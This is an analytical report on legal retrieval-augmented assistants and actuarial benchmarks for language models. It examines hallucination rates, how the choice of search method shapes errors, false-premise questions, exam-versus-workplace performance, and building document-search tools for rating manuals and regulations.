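The Stanford researchers could see what the commercial tools had retrieved, but they could not swap a tool's search method or model to find out which had caused an error. Researchers can make these swaps when they build their own assistants. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) compared eight assistants, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four models.

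### How the test worked

Each assistant answered questions in English about the GDPR and in French about Luxembourg's civil code. The same team had built the question set for an earlier paper, *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026). GPT-4 generated the questions and reference answers, and one legal expert checked them. The set contains 317 validated questions, 149 on the GDPR and 168 on the civil code.

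One search method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. In a collection of 200 passages, the usual formula gives a word that appears in five of them (say, "pseudonymisation") about twelve times the weight of a word that appears in 150 ("data"). Each repetition of a word adds less to a passage's score, and the formula adjusts for passage length. BM25 ignores meaning, so it doesn't match "leak" in a question with "breach" in a passage.

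The other method, E5, compares embeddings, so it can connect those two words. *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2024) describes how E5's developers built it by further training Mistral-7B, a small language model.

The four models that wrote the answers were GPT-5, GPT-4 (the GPT-4o version), Mixtral-8x7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Anyone can download the last two and run them on their own computers. Newer models have superseded all four, including GPT-5, which dates from August 2025. The error rates describe these older systems, but the effects of search and answer length should also apply to newer ones.

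Software split each answer into claims and checked each one against other texts. *RefChecker* (2024) sets out the three possible labels: the text supports the claim, contradicts it, or does not settle it. For the main rate, Das and colleagues used figures based on a definition from *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which counts a claim as a hallucination only if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supports it. In this section, "unsupported" claims are those that meet this definition.

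That definition differs from the one used elsewhere in this report. Under it, a true statement from the model's training counts as a hallucination if no text available to the checker supports it, and a false statement does not count if a retrieved passage appears to support it.

### Error rates for claims and for answers

| Search and model | GDPR: claims per answer | GDPR: unsupported claims | GDPR: answers with at least one | Civil code: unsupported claims | Civil code: answers with at least one |
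|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 4.1% | 15.5% |
| BM25 + Mixtral | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| BM25 + Llama | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 4.9% | 22.0% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| E5 + Mixtral | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| E5 + Llama | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 11.2% | 32.1% |

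GPT-5 with BM25 had the lowest claim-level rate on both texts, and Llama had the highest. On the GDPR, three assistants tied for the lowest answer-level rate, 20.1%, even though their claim-level rates ranged from 1.5% to 3.4%. GPT-5 made far more claims per answer than the other two, so it had more chances to get one wrong.

If every claim in an answer has the same probability p of being unsupported, independently of the others, then an answer with n claims contains at least one unsupported claim with probability

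1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For GPT-5 with BM25 on the GDPR, p is 0.015 and n averages 17.9, so the formula predicts about 24%. Das and colleagues observed 20.1%, or 30 of 149 answers. The observed figure is lower partly because errors cluster, and half of those 30 answers had more than one unsupported claim. Answer lengths also varied a lot, which lowers the expected figure a little. Clustering was much stronger for Llama with BM25 on the civil code, where the formula predicts about 70% and the observed rate was 45.8%.

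That last result may be due more to the search than to Llama. The earlier paper reports the share of claims in the reference answers that appeared in the retrieved passages. Since the search runs before the model writes, this share should hardly depend on the model. For BM25 on the civil code, however, it was about 65% in the runs with Llama and Mixtral and about 91% in the runs with the two GPT models. Whatever the reason, Llama and Mixtral seem to have worked from worse passages. With E5, this share was about 80% for all four models, and Llama still had the highest answer-level rate on the civil code, though it was lower, at 32.1%.

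An answer with few unsupported claims can also be wrong in other ways. In the GDPR answers from GPT-5 with BM25, another 49% of claims matched a retrieved passage but not the reference answer. Many of these were probably true details that the reference answer left out, but the group would also include rules applied to the wrong situation, and the software cannot distinguish the two. The answers also omitted about 22% of the points in the reference answers.

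### Why a different search method changed GPT-5's results

Replacing BM25 with E5 raised GPT-5's answer-level rate on the GDPR from 20.1% to 36.2%, although nothing else in the system changed.

| GPT-5 on the GDPR | BM25 | E5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-answer claims covered by the retrieved passages | 86.1% | 65.4% |
| Claims per answer | 17.9 | 9.5 |
| Unsupported claims | 1.5% | 5.6% |
| Answers with an unsupported claim | 20.1% | 36.2% |
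| Contradicted claims | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Answers with a contradicted claim | 10.7% | 5.3% |

The first row probably explains most of it. E5 missed more of the relevant law, and GPT-5 filled the gaps from memory. The share of its claims that were correct but absent from the passages rose from 1.6% to 8.6%. (The 1.6% may be a misprint, because that system's three published shares add up to 94% instead of 100%.) The share of claims that nothing supported rose nearly fourfold.

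Shorter answers partly offset the effect of the higher claim-level rate. At the old claim-level rate, cutting the answers to 9.5 claims would have lowered the expected answer-level rate to about 13%. If the answers had stayed at their old length, the new claim-level rate would have raised it to about 64%. Together, the two changes give an expected rate of 42%, compared with the observed 36.2%.

With BM25, the 149 answers contained 51 unsupported claims among roughly 2,700, or about one in 52. With E5, they contained 97 among roughly 1,400, or about one in 15. The BM25 version is more accurate, but a reviewer has to read about 50 supported claims for every unsupported one.

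The number of answers with at least one contradicted claim fell from about 16 to about eight, but the average share of contradicted claims rose from 0.9% to 1.5%, so the contradictions became concentrated in fewer answers. The fall is poor evidence that the answers became safer, partly because a claim can only contradict a text that deals with its subject. If the search misses the relevant article, a false claim about it may count as unsupported instead of contradicted.

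This result may not be real. Judged against a legal expert's labels, RefChecker found one of the seven contradicted claims about the GDPR and wrongly flagged about 37 others as contradicted. It was much better at recognising support, since about 85% of the GDPR claims it labelled as supported were.

In five of the 16 comparisons, the contradiction rate is higher than the main hallucination rate, even though Das and colleagues describe it as a stricter count of the same hallucinations. GPT-5 with BM25, for example, had contradicted claims in 16.6% of its civil-code answers and unsupported ones in only 8.3%. One possible explanation is that one passage can support a claim that another contradicts. Whatever the reason, subtracting one rate from the other does not give the share of answers that were merely unsupported.

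E5 was not worse for every model. GPT-4's answer-level rate on the GDPR fell from 30.9% to 20.1% with E5, because its answers became half as long while its claim-level rate hardly changed. *CanLegalRAGBench*, a test on Canadian case law, also found retrieval sensitive to design choices. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) used 100 expert-written questions on a criminal-law manual from the Australian state of Victoria. It reports that the choice of embedding model affected results more than anything else and that poor retrieval often led to more hallucinations. The paper also recommends a particular embedding product, so independent confirmation would be useful.

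### Questions written by hand

The team then had an outside legal expert write 142 new questions, half on each text, and ran them on the six assistants that did not use Mixtral. The GPT systems again generally beat the Llama systems, but the results for search reversed. Das and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the main patterns held.

| Answers with an unsupported claim | GDPR: BM25 | GDPR: E5 | Civil code: BM25 | Civil code: E5 |
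|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 18.3% | 33.8% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4 | 18.3% | 4.2% | 9.9% | 8.5% |
| Llama | 42.3% | 25.4% | 40.8% | 33.8% |

E5 did better in all six comparisons. GPT-5 with BM25, the best system on the original questions, did no better on the civil code than Llama with E5. A likely reason is that GPT-4 had generated the original questions from the laws, so they probably shared the laws' vocabulary, which BM25 depends on, while a person writing questions from scratch uses other words. A firm choosing a search method should therefore test it on questions its own staff have asked, since questions generated from the documents could lead it to choose the wrong method.

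The hand-written set is also the better test of false premises, because the original benchmark had only 13 such questions. One asked how the GDPR requires firms to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it does not require. Many of the assistants accepted the premise and elaborated on it. Mixtral with BM25 produced an unsupported claim on each of the five false-premise questions about the civil code, while GPT-5 with BM25 produced none on any of the 13.

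GPT-5 had a perfect score on the 13 original questions, but not on the expert's false-premise questions. The expert wrote 26 about the GDPR and, judging by the published percentages, 31 about the civil code. GPT-5 with BM25 made unsupported claims on about 18 of these 57, or 32%. At that rate, it would have had less than a 1% chance of answering all 13 original questions without an unsupported claim, so the expert's false premises were probably harder to spot. On the GDPR, all six assistants did worse on false premises than on general research questions. The commercial tools in the Stanford test handled most of their false-premise questions, but an assistant that a firm configures itself may not.

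The benchmark is weakest in its coverage of questions that depend on place or date. It has only three, and Das and colleagues left them out of the analysis. Each assistant searched a single legal text, so none had to choose between jurisdictions or between an old rule and its replacement. Wrong choices of this kind caused many of the errors in the Stanford test.

### Experts, officials and citizens

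Each benchmark question also has a label for the kind of person who might ask it. Citizens' questions are mostly about single facts, such as the age at which a child can consent to data processing. Officials' questions are about compliance and institutional duties. Experts' questions require interpreting rules, such as the conditions for sending data to a country without an approved level of protection.

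Das and colleagues conclude that questions from non-experts were particularly difficult. Their figures support this mainly for the open models using BM25 on the civil code, which were given poor passages. In those runs, Llama's answer-level rate was 26.2% on experts' questions, 72.4% on officials' and 80.0% on citizens'. With E5, its rate on citizens' questions was 22.9%, lower than on experts'. In 12 of the 16 combinations of assistant and legal text, citizens' questions produced fewer faulty answers than experts' questions. GPT-5 with E5 made unsupported claims in 5.0% of its answers to citizens' GDPR questions and 38.5% of its answers to experts'. Officials' questions show no consistent pattern.

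This does not show that assistants are safer for the public, because the benchmark's citizens ask clear questions that one article can often answer. Real people have to describe a situation, and they may not know which facts matter. *LexPilot* (2026) reports a small experiment with 16 Chinese undergraduates, half of them law students. Each participant read the claims and facts of a real civil case for two minutes, then, writing from memory as the plaintiff, asked a legal assistant whether the claims would succeed. The law students included 86.6% of the details that experts had marked as important, compared with 68.1% for the others, whose messages were of similar length.

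An assistant that never learns a decisive fact can give an answer that is wrong for the person asking, even though its sources fully support it. The claim-level check would not detect this error.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) predicts that legal AI will do much worse for people who represent themselves than tests with lawyers' questions suggest. It bases this partly on general tests in which typing and grammar mistakes cut performance by roughly 20% to 33%. The prediction is plausible, but those tests were not about law. Measuring the effect would require giving the same cases to lawyers and laypeople and grading the advice each group received.

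### Statutes and precedents in the Japanese bar exam

The GDPR and the civil code are both legislation, so the Luxembourg test leaves out court decisions. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada measured errors about both legislation and court decisions in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (April 2026). They gave 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams to GPT-4o, o3 (an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025) and Claude 3 Opus, all since superseded. None of the models had a search tool.

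A law graduate checked every law and precedent mentioned in the 189 answers. Of the 2,575 mentions of laws, 14.8% were false, compared with 66.9% of the 441 mentions of precedents. A mention counted as false if its name or number matched no real source or if a quotation contradicted the original. A real precedent cited for something it did not decide could pass this check, so the true share of misleading citations may be higher. The higher rate for precedents fits the account by Kalai and colleagues, in which models make more errors about facts that appear rarely in training data. Textbooks and websites repeat the main articles of a code far more often than they cite most individual judgments.

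Choi and colleagues posed each question in three ways: alone, with sample answers to earlier exam questions, and with those answers plus the text of relevant statutes. A legally trained member of the team picked the statutes by hand, so the third version was close to a perfect search. The table gives the share of false mentions among all mentions of laws and precedents.

| Model | Question alone | With sample answers | With sample answers and statutes |
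|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.7% | 30.8% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.6% | 17.6% | 5.1% |

Supplying the law helped every model, but some much more than others. Compared with sample answers alone, it cut Claude's rate by more than two thirds and GPT-4o's by about a tenth. The added material contained no precedents, the kind of source the models got wrong most often.

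GPT-4o's rates were low partly because it cited few sources. When given only the question, it mentioned about five sources per answer, while o3 mentioned about 32, of which 11 were false. Yet the law professors who graded the essays gave o3 an average of 29.8 out of 100 and GPT-4o 16.2. The grade for a whole essay is therefore a poor guide to how many citations a reviewer will have to correct.

The statutes improved the legal reasoning less. They raised Claude's average score from 30.4 to 37.1, but o3 and GPT-4o each gained only about one point. Among the answers the graders commented on, complaints about missing or incorrect statutes fell from 11 of 32 to 6 of 36, while complaints about poor application of the law to the facts barely changed, from 10 of 32 to 10 of 36.

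## Tests of language models on actuarial problems

Like a legal answer, an actuarial answer can misstate a rule or apply it badly, but it can also get a number wrong. *CRAN Task View*, a guide to actuarial software, describes actuaries as experts in the likelihood and financial consequences of future events (Dutang and Goulet, 2026). Much of actuaries' work is calculating premiums (the price of insurance), reserves (money an insurer holds for claims it has yet to pay) and pension liabilities (today's value of the benefits a pension scheme has promised).

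### A plausible figure that is 5% out

Suppose a pension scheme owes a former employee 20 yearly payments of 10,000, and the interest rate is 5%. A payment due in t years is worth 10,000 ÷ 1.05ᵗ today. If the payments fall at the end of each year, their total value is

10,000 × (1 − 1.05⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.05 = 124,622

If the payments fall at the start of each year instead of the end, each comes a year sooner and the total is 1.05 times as large, or 130,853. Actuaries call a series of payments at the end of each year an annuity-immediate and one with payments at the start an annuity-due.

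An assistant that uses the year-end formula for a contract that pays at the start of the year gets the liability wrong by about 5%. The correct and incorrect figures are both well below the 200,000 that the scheme will eventually pay, so a reviewer who asks only whether the size looks reasonable would accept either. A citation check would not catch the error, because the assistant could link to a textbook page that gives the year-end formula correctly.

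Later events rarely reveal such an error either, because even correctly calculated estimates differ from the outcome. Insurers often set reserves with the chain-ladder method, which assumes that new claims will develop as older ones did. If total payments on past years' accidents grew by half between the first year and the second, an insurer that has paid 1,200 on the latest year's accidents expects to pay another 600. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) applied the method to accident insurance claims whose final cost was known. The reserve was 23,064 and the true cost 24,212, a shortfall of 4.7%, and the paper concludes that the method seems to work well on these data. *What Paid Triangles Identify about Reserve Uncertainty* (2026) compared chain-ladder reserves with outcomes in 452 insurance portfolios. In the median portfolio, the difference was 44% of the reserve.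 With differences that large, an insurer could make a 5% calculation error every year and attribute the results to chance.

The Society of Actuaries (2026) recommends human review of AI output on pricing, reserves and capital. Two tests from 2026 suggest the kinds of mistakes those reviewers would have to catch.

### Exam questions, case studies and spreadsheets

*INS-ActBench* (Chen, Lin and Xu, 2026), a three-part test from July 2026, gave nine models 12,050 questions adapted from the exam materials of 16 actuarial associations.

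The knowledge part has 9,749 multiple-choice questions with one right answer each, and about 88% of them involve numbers. The case part has 1,149 questions about companies described in files that average 58,000 tokens (words or word fragments). Each question lists several statements, and the model must select exactly the correct ones. The practice part has 636 spreadsheet tasks and 516 tasks in R, a programming language for statistics. The model writes code, the researchers run it, and software compares the resulting numbers with the reference answers.

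A number in the practice part counts as correct if it is within 0.2% of the reference. For the annuity worth 130,853, this would allow an error of about 262 in either direction, so the year-end figure would fail by a wide margin. The limit also penalises early rounding, so a model that rounded an inflation rate of 2.94% to 2.9% would get no credit.

The table gives average accuracy. The overall score is the plain average of the three parts.

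| | Knowledge | Cases | Spreadsheets | R code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 56.3% | 67.7% | 71.1% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 55.5% | 67.0% | 69.0% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.3% | 43.9% | 55.2% | 69.6% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.1% | 43.3% | 60.6% | 71.3% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 44.6% | 47.4% | 69.8% | 63.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.9% | 24.8% | 29.5% | 69.0% | 47.6% |
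| Qwen3.5 35B | 38.1% | 20.2% | 16.3% | 64.0% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.4% | 21.0% | 2.7% | 54.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34.7% | 16.7% | 1.0% | 44.4% | 24.0% |
| Five people | 84.4% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 90.7% | 83.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the leading models know actuarial science well but cannot yet do actuarial work reliably. The scoring rule probably explains part of the sharp drop in scores from knowledge questions to case questions. One sample case question lists eight statements about an airline's debt, six of them correct, and a model that found only five of the six would score zero. A model that judged each of eight statements correctly 93% of the time, independently, would get the whole question right only 0.93⁸ = 56% of the time. These figures match GPT-5.5's scores of 93% on knowledge and 56% on cases. For the same reason, error rates in legal tests are higher when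 counted per answer than per claim.

But the people worked under the same rule and averaged 80%, so the models did do worse on cases. When the researchers gave half credit for incomplete selections, GPT-5.5 rose to 64.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 69.5%, which put Gemini ahead. Every model's score rose because the models left out correct statements more often than they picked wrong ones. Omissions are hard for a reviewer to catch, because a reviewer can check every sentence in an answer and still not notice that something is missing.

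Six models had R scores between 69% and 71%, although their spreadsheet scores ranged from 30% to 68%. A shared obstacle, perhaps in the wording of the tasks or the way the software read the output, may have limited all six R scores. The spreadsheet score is an average over the answer cells, so a workbook with 90% of its cells right earns 90%, even though an insurer might have to discard it.

### Five people and 300 questions

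The human baseline comes from one person with a doctorate in actuarial science, three with master's degrees and one undergraduate. Each answered 300 questions, 100 from each part, on an offline computer with Excel, R and electronic textbooks. They spent about 20 hours each, or four minutes per question.

All five people outscored every model on cases (at least 72%, against at most 56% for the models) and on practical tasks (at least 77%, against at most 69%). On knowledge, the five scored between 70% and 92%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than all of them.

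These gaps are too large to be explained by the choice of questions, but five people are too few to represent a profession. Chen and colleagues paid each person the equivalent of one day's regular pay, but do not report whether any of them was a qualified actuary. Scores within single subjects mean very little. Each person answered only about 15 questions on actuarial modelling, and scores on these ranged from 40% to 93%. The material is hard even for candidates who have studied for it. The Casualty Actuarial Society, a US-based body for actuaries in property and liability insurance, reports that 236 of the 509 people who took its first modern statistics exam in summer 2026 passed (CAS, 2026).

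Whether the people or the models score higher overall depends on the weighting. If each part counts equally, the people lead GPT-5.5 by ten points. If each question counts equally, the knowledge part has the most weight, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leads the people by 88% to 83%. For an insurer, the score on the part most like its own use of the tool would be more useful than either overall score.

### Types of calculation error

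Chen and colleagues sorted the failed practice tasks into three classes. One spreadsheet task is to use monthly values of a price index to calculate the year-on-year inflation rate for every month from 2004 to 2019. The index was 173.3 in January 2003 and 178.4 in January 2004, so the first answer is 178.4 ÷ 173.3 − 1 = 2.94%. The table illustrates each class with invented mistakes.

| Class | What goes wrong | Example | What the reviewer sees |
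|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call failure | The model never produces a working operation | The code does not run | An empty sheet |
| Function usage error | The model uses the tool but mishandles data, references or functions | The formula divides by the February 2003 figure | 2.65% |
| Modelling and calculation error | The tool works, but the model or formula is wrong | The formula divides the rise by the later index | 2.86% |

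Chen and colleagues attribute tool call failures to the tools alone, modelling and calculation errors to gaps in actuarial knowledge alone, and function usage errors to both. Tool call failures made up only a small share, so most failures involved actuarial knowledge at least partly. Because function usage errors have both causes, it is hard to tell how much improving the software alone would help.

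The most common failures are slightly wrong numbers, which are also the errors a reviewer is least likely to notice. An empty sheet is obvious, but an inflation rate of 2.86% looks as plausible as 2.94%.

One of the R tasks shows how a modelling error can reverse a conclusion. Two examiners have marked the same ten answers, and the task is to test whether their average marks differ. The right method is a paired test, which compares the two marks for each answer. It gives a p-value of 0.019, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the examiners did not differ on average, so the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. A model that overlooked the pairing and ran an ordinary two-sample test would get a p-value of about 0.25 and find no significant difference, even though its code would run without a warning and its arithmetic would be correct.

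Models make different kinds of errors on everyday calculations. In *ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and Smietanska (2025) tested five models from 2025 on 500 practical calculation questions and found that 35% of the errors were mainly about rounding and 33% were calculation mistakes. The researchers' company makes online calculators, so they have an interest in the result. But the contrast is plausible, because in the practice part of Chen and colleagues' test the computer does the arithmetic. This prevents multiplication mistakes, but the model still has to choose what to multiply.

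Numerical questions are no longer the main difficulty for the strongest models. On the knowledge questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on numerical items than on the others. Qwen3 14B, a smaller model, scored 36% on numerical items and 72% on the rest. Insurers might consider small models like this one because they can run them on their own computers and keep customer data in-house. The test may be harsh on such models, though, because the instructions required every model to reply with only one letter, which leaves a model that does not reason before replying no room to do a calculation.

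### Models that write and check the questions

*ActuBench* (April 2026) uses questions written by language models instead of questions from past exams. One model drafts a question and its answer from a learning objective in the International Actuarial Association's syllabus and from notes on Wikipedia articles. A second model writes three wrong options, each meant to catch a particular mistake. A third checks the question, answer and options, and sends faulty ones back to be fixed once. A helper model summarises the Wikipedia articles and labels the topics.

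In one sample question, the logarithm of a random quantity X is normally distributed with mean 1.2 and variance 0.09, and the task is to find the mean and variance of the logarithm of 4X². This logarithm equals ln 4 + 2 ln X, so its mean is 1.386 + 2.4 = 3.786 and its variance is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36. One wrong option leaves out the ln 4, and another doubles the variance instead of quadrupling it.

The checking model flagged about three in five of the drafted questions and just under half of the sets of wrong options. About three quarters of the flagged questions passed after repair. The rest, around one in six of all questions, stayed in the pool with a warning label. In preliminary trials, models that checked their own drafts flagged problems much less often. This supports using a different model as the checker, although a high flag rate does not prove that the flags were correct.

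*ActuBench* reports results for 50 models on two sets of 100 questions. The first set is multiple choice. The second consists entirely of calculation problems, which the models answer in their own words. Another language model, the judge, extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with the known one. The judge can accept small numerical differences but is not allowed to solve the problem again.

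Claude Opus 4.6 in its reasoning mode, GPT-5 mini, o3 and o4-mini tied at 98% on multiple choice. The most expensive of them cost more than $1.50 for the full set, and the cheapest about nine cents. When models had to write their own answers, the best score fell to 87%, and the strongest reasoning models scored about 15 points higher than good models without reasoning. Several leading models scored 10 to 15 points lower than on multiple choice, while a number of weaker ones scored 10 to 20 points higher, possibly because the judge was lenient about numbers.

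According to the paper, the multiple-choice format inflated the top scores. Answer options can indeed provide clues that a workplace question does not. A sample question in Chen and colleagues' test asks for the value of 100 a year, paid at the start of each year, to a 45-year-old in poor health. The answer is 1,700, and the options run from 1,700 to 1,740. Leaving out the first payment gives 1,600, which matches no option, so a model that made this mistake would have a cue to try again.

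*ActuBench* uses different questions for its multiple-choice and free-answer sets, so comparing scores on the two cannot isolate the effect of the format. The multiple-choice questions were the 100 that the tested models found hardest in a pool of 200, and fewer than half are calculations. The free-answer questions came from another pool. A score near 90% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so small differences in rank are not meaningful.

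Choosing the hardest questions risks selecting ones with wrong answer keys, which look hard because good models' correct answers are marked wrong. The scores of 98% suggest that few wrong keys remained, unless the models made the same mistakes as the model that wrote the key.

The study used only one judge, so nobody yet knows how much the ranking depends on that choice. It names testing a second judge as the most important follow-up. The choice can matter for essay answers. In an exam for financial analysts, human graders scored them 5.6 points higher, on average, than model graders did, according to The Daily Upside's *AI Bots Passed the CFA Level III Exam*. The effect should be smaller here because a judge has less discretion over a single final number than over an essay. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by using software that compares numbers under a fixed rule.

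### Had the models seen the questions before?

Actuarial associations publish many of their old exams, so a model's training data may include both the questions and the answers. Chen and colleagues checked the knowledge part of their test for this problem in three ways, using GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The researchers searched Google for distinctive 13-word phrases from about 5% of the questions. The official exam page appeared in the top ten results for 6.9% of the sampled questions. GPT-5.5 scored three points higher on the questions it appeared for than on the others, while Claude and Gemini scored slightly lower. The check is weak because it found only about 34 such questions and did not count copies on student forums.

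They also asked the models to reconstruct the answer options from the question alone. The models could seldom reconstruct any option except the correct one, which they could work out.

The best evidence on whether the models memorised answers comes from exam questions released in May 2026, which are unlikely to be in their training data. GPT-5.5 scored 94.5% on these and 93.2% on older questions. Gemini also scored about a point higher on the new questions, and Claude about a point lower. Memorisation therefore probably explains little of the high scores. The models may still have learned the recurring types of question, as human candidates do. If so, they would do less well on types of problem that exams don't include.

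The researchers did not run these checks on the case and practice parts, which they had rewritten heavily.

### From exam skill to workplace guidance

An exam question states its assumptions, such as the interest rate, the mortality table and whether payments fall at the start or the end of the year. At work, an actuary has to find these in a policy document or a standard, and often has to decide which standard applies. A high score on exam questions is therefore evidence that a model can calculate correctly when given the right assumptions.

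Neither test is a good measure of how models handle local rules. *ActuBench* relies on English Wikipedia, which has little on national actuarial standards or the technical detail of European insurance regulation. Chen and colleagues compare questions by source. GPT-5.5 scored 43% on cases from the British association, 55% on those from the North American societies and 74% on those from the other 13 associations. Chen and colleagues attribute such differences to local regulation, but the exams may differ in difficulty, and it would be surprising if models knew local rules best in the countries with smaller associations.

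Reserving also depends on facts outside the data. If a claims department started paying faster, for example, the chain-ladder method would project larger total claims from the extra early payments and set the reserve too high. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) warns that automated systems may detect statistical changes but miss operational ones that an experienced actuary would recognise. It proposes that these systems draft explanations of why reserves moved, while the actuary still chooses the method.

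The practice part may understate what models can do at work because it gives them only one attempt. In The Actuary's *Actuaries Take on AI*, an actuary asked a much older version of ChatGPT to compute life expectancy from a dataset. It made an error at first but recovered quickly. Such a recovery helps only if a person or an automatic test notices the first error.

### Newer models

Neither paper covers models released since the summer of 2026, so the nearest evidence comes from accounting and financial analysis. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes a set of 160 accounting tasks at ten simulated companies. On a typical attempt, Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the experts' criteria and GPT-5.6 Sol met 51.5%. Mercor stresses that models rarely succeeded consistently. By contrast, *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025) reports that models failed the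 second of the three financial analyst exams in 2023 but passed mock versions of all three by 2025. This gap between exam and workplace results looks similar to the one in actuarial work, though accounting is a different field.

*Argo-Bench* (2026) tests the latest models on company data tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score. Its score rose by 27 points between the lowest and highest effort settings, which control how much reasoning a model does before it answers. In *ActuBench*, switching on reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on multiple-choice questions from 85% to 98%, at nearly five times the cost. The vendor of a pre-built tool may choose a cheaper setting, so a buyer cannot assume a published score for the model applies to the product.

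GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon passed all 24 runs of a small test on fictional insurance rules, according to Coverage Cat's *AI benchmark* (2026). The company wrote the test itself, and no person had yet labelled the saved answers, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would handle reserves or pensions.

The Casualty Actuarial Society is funding a test it can repeat whenever a new model appears. Its *2026 Request for Proposals* (2026) states that the profession lacks a standard framework for evaluating models on classification tasks, such as sorting claims or flagging fraud. The project excludes open-ended work such as drafting reserve reports, and the final paper is due in June 2027.

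An insurer can build its own small test sooner. Actuarial Review relays advice to record known successes and failures and turn them into a test set. A pension team could start with the question about 20 payments of 10,000, remove the payment date from it, and put the date in the scheme's rules, where the assistant would have to find it in practice.

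## Assistants actuaries use for manuals, regulations and standards

A typical actuarial search is for a payment date in a pension scheme's rules. Actuaries who price insurance consult rating manuals, which contain the rules and factors for calculating premiums, and filings, in which insurers justify their rates to regulators. Other actuaries search state insurance rules or the profession's standards of practice. *From Hype to Help* (March–April 2026), James Li's article for the Casualty Actuarial Society, describes how an actuary can build an assistant for such searches with a short Python program. Li, a consultant at the insurer Amerisure, tried it on study materials and expects it to work on other documents.

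### From a folder of PDFs to an answer

Li first checks that software can extract the text from each PDF. Scanned pages usually need optical character recognition, which turns a picture of a page into searchable text. He then treats each page as one passage, stores it with its file name and page number, and computes its embedding.

Retrieval errors are easy to miss because the program may still give an answer. Yin, Shen and Alvarado (2024), in *Important concepts and tools for building customized private GPTs*, loaded more than ten files into GPT4All, a desktop program, and asked a question that was answered in a box in one of the PDFs. The program retrieved four passages, none of which contained the answer, and replied incorrectly. When they saved the contents of the box as a separate text file, the program found it and answered correctly. But the new file also contained the question, which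 made it an easy match, and the researchers already knew where the answer was. The experiment shows that complex page layouts can keep the search from finding a rule, but not that plain text would fix the problem for other questions.

Li treats each page as one passage, which makes citations simple, but rules often run over a page break. Suppose page 212 of a property insurer's rating manual gives a 10% discount for buildings with sprinklers, and page 213 withdraws it for buildings that store flammable liquids. An underwriter asks what discount a paint warehouse with sprinklers should get. If the search returns only page 212, the assistant will probably answer "10% (page 212)". On a $20,000 premium, the insurer would undercharge by $2,000. If whole pages work badly, Li suggests letting neighbouring passages overlap slightly. That would help here if the exclusion came near the top of page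 213.

For each question, the program sends the best-matching pages to a language model and instructs it to use only those pages, cite them in a fixed format, and indicate if they do not contain the answer. Li runs the embeddings and the drafting as separate steps, so a firm can run one on its own computers and rent the other. If it rents the drafting model, the question and the retrieved pages leave the firm, which may matter for confidential filings.

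The model receives only the retrieved pages, so when it declines to answer, as instructed, the answer is missing from those pages. Users could easily overlook that it may still be elsewhere in the manual, on a page that the search ranked too low. An actuary should therefore search the manual by hand after a refusal before concluding that no rule exists.

Li's workflow has no numbered step for human checking, but he offers a rule of thumb: "Can't see the source? Don't trust the answer." He also warns that the model occasionally goes beyond the cited passages, which is easiest to spot when the user can see the retrieved text. The rule is sound but insufficient. In the warehouse example, the underwriter can see the source, and page 212 supports a 10% discount, but someone has to read the next page to find the mistake.

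Li reports that the assistant saved him time and followed his documents more closely than a general chatbot did. He gives no measurements of either, and no error rate.

Questions about a rating manual often require a calculation as well as a rule. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Large Language Models*, the data scientist Xuan You recommended at the society's 2025 annual meeting that the model pass calculations to ordinary software. For exploratory queries, a person can approve the code before it runs. If the model passed on an incorrect 10% discount, the software would still apply it.

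### Rules that refer to other rules

Exceptions in insurance regulation are often many pages away from the rule they modify. Mexico regulates insurers through a law, the LISF, with 510 articles, and a set of detailed rules, the CUSF, with 1,833 provisions. Article 121 of the LISF deals with technical reserves, but a reader needs Title 5 of the CUSF to learn which reserves and how to calculate them.

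*Actuarial Regulation Assistant*, a developer's account of a tool for searching both texts, explains why a PDF reader's search function works poorly for this. A search for "technical reserves" finds every mention but doesn't distinguish the article that defines them from the thirty or so that mention them in passing. It also misses relevant provisions that use other words.

The developer's first version gave whole chapters to a language model, which invented article numbers. For instance, it cited Article 247 when the relevant one was Article 201. The developer then split the chapters into 2,354 files, one for each article or provision, because whole chapters were too coarse for the search. One chapter contained 82 provisions that shared the same ten keywords.

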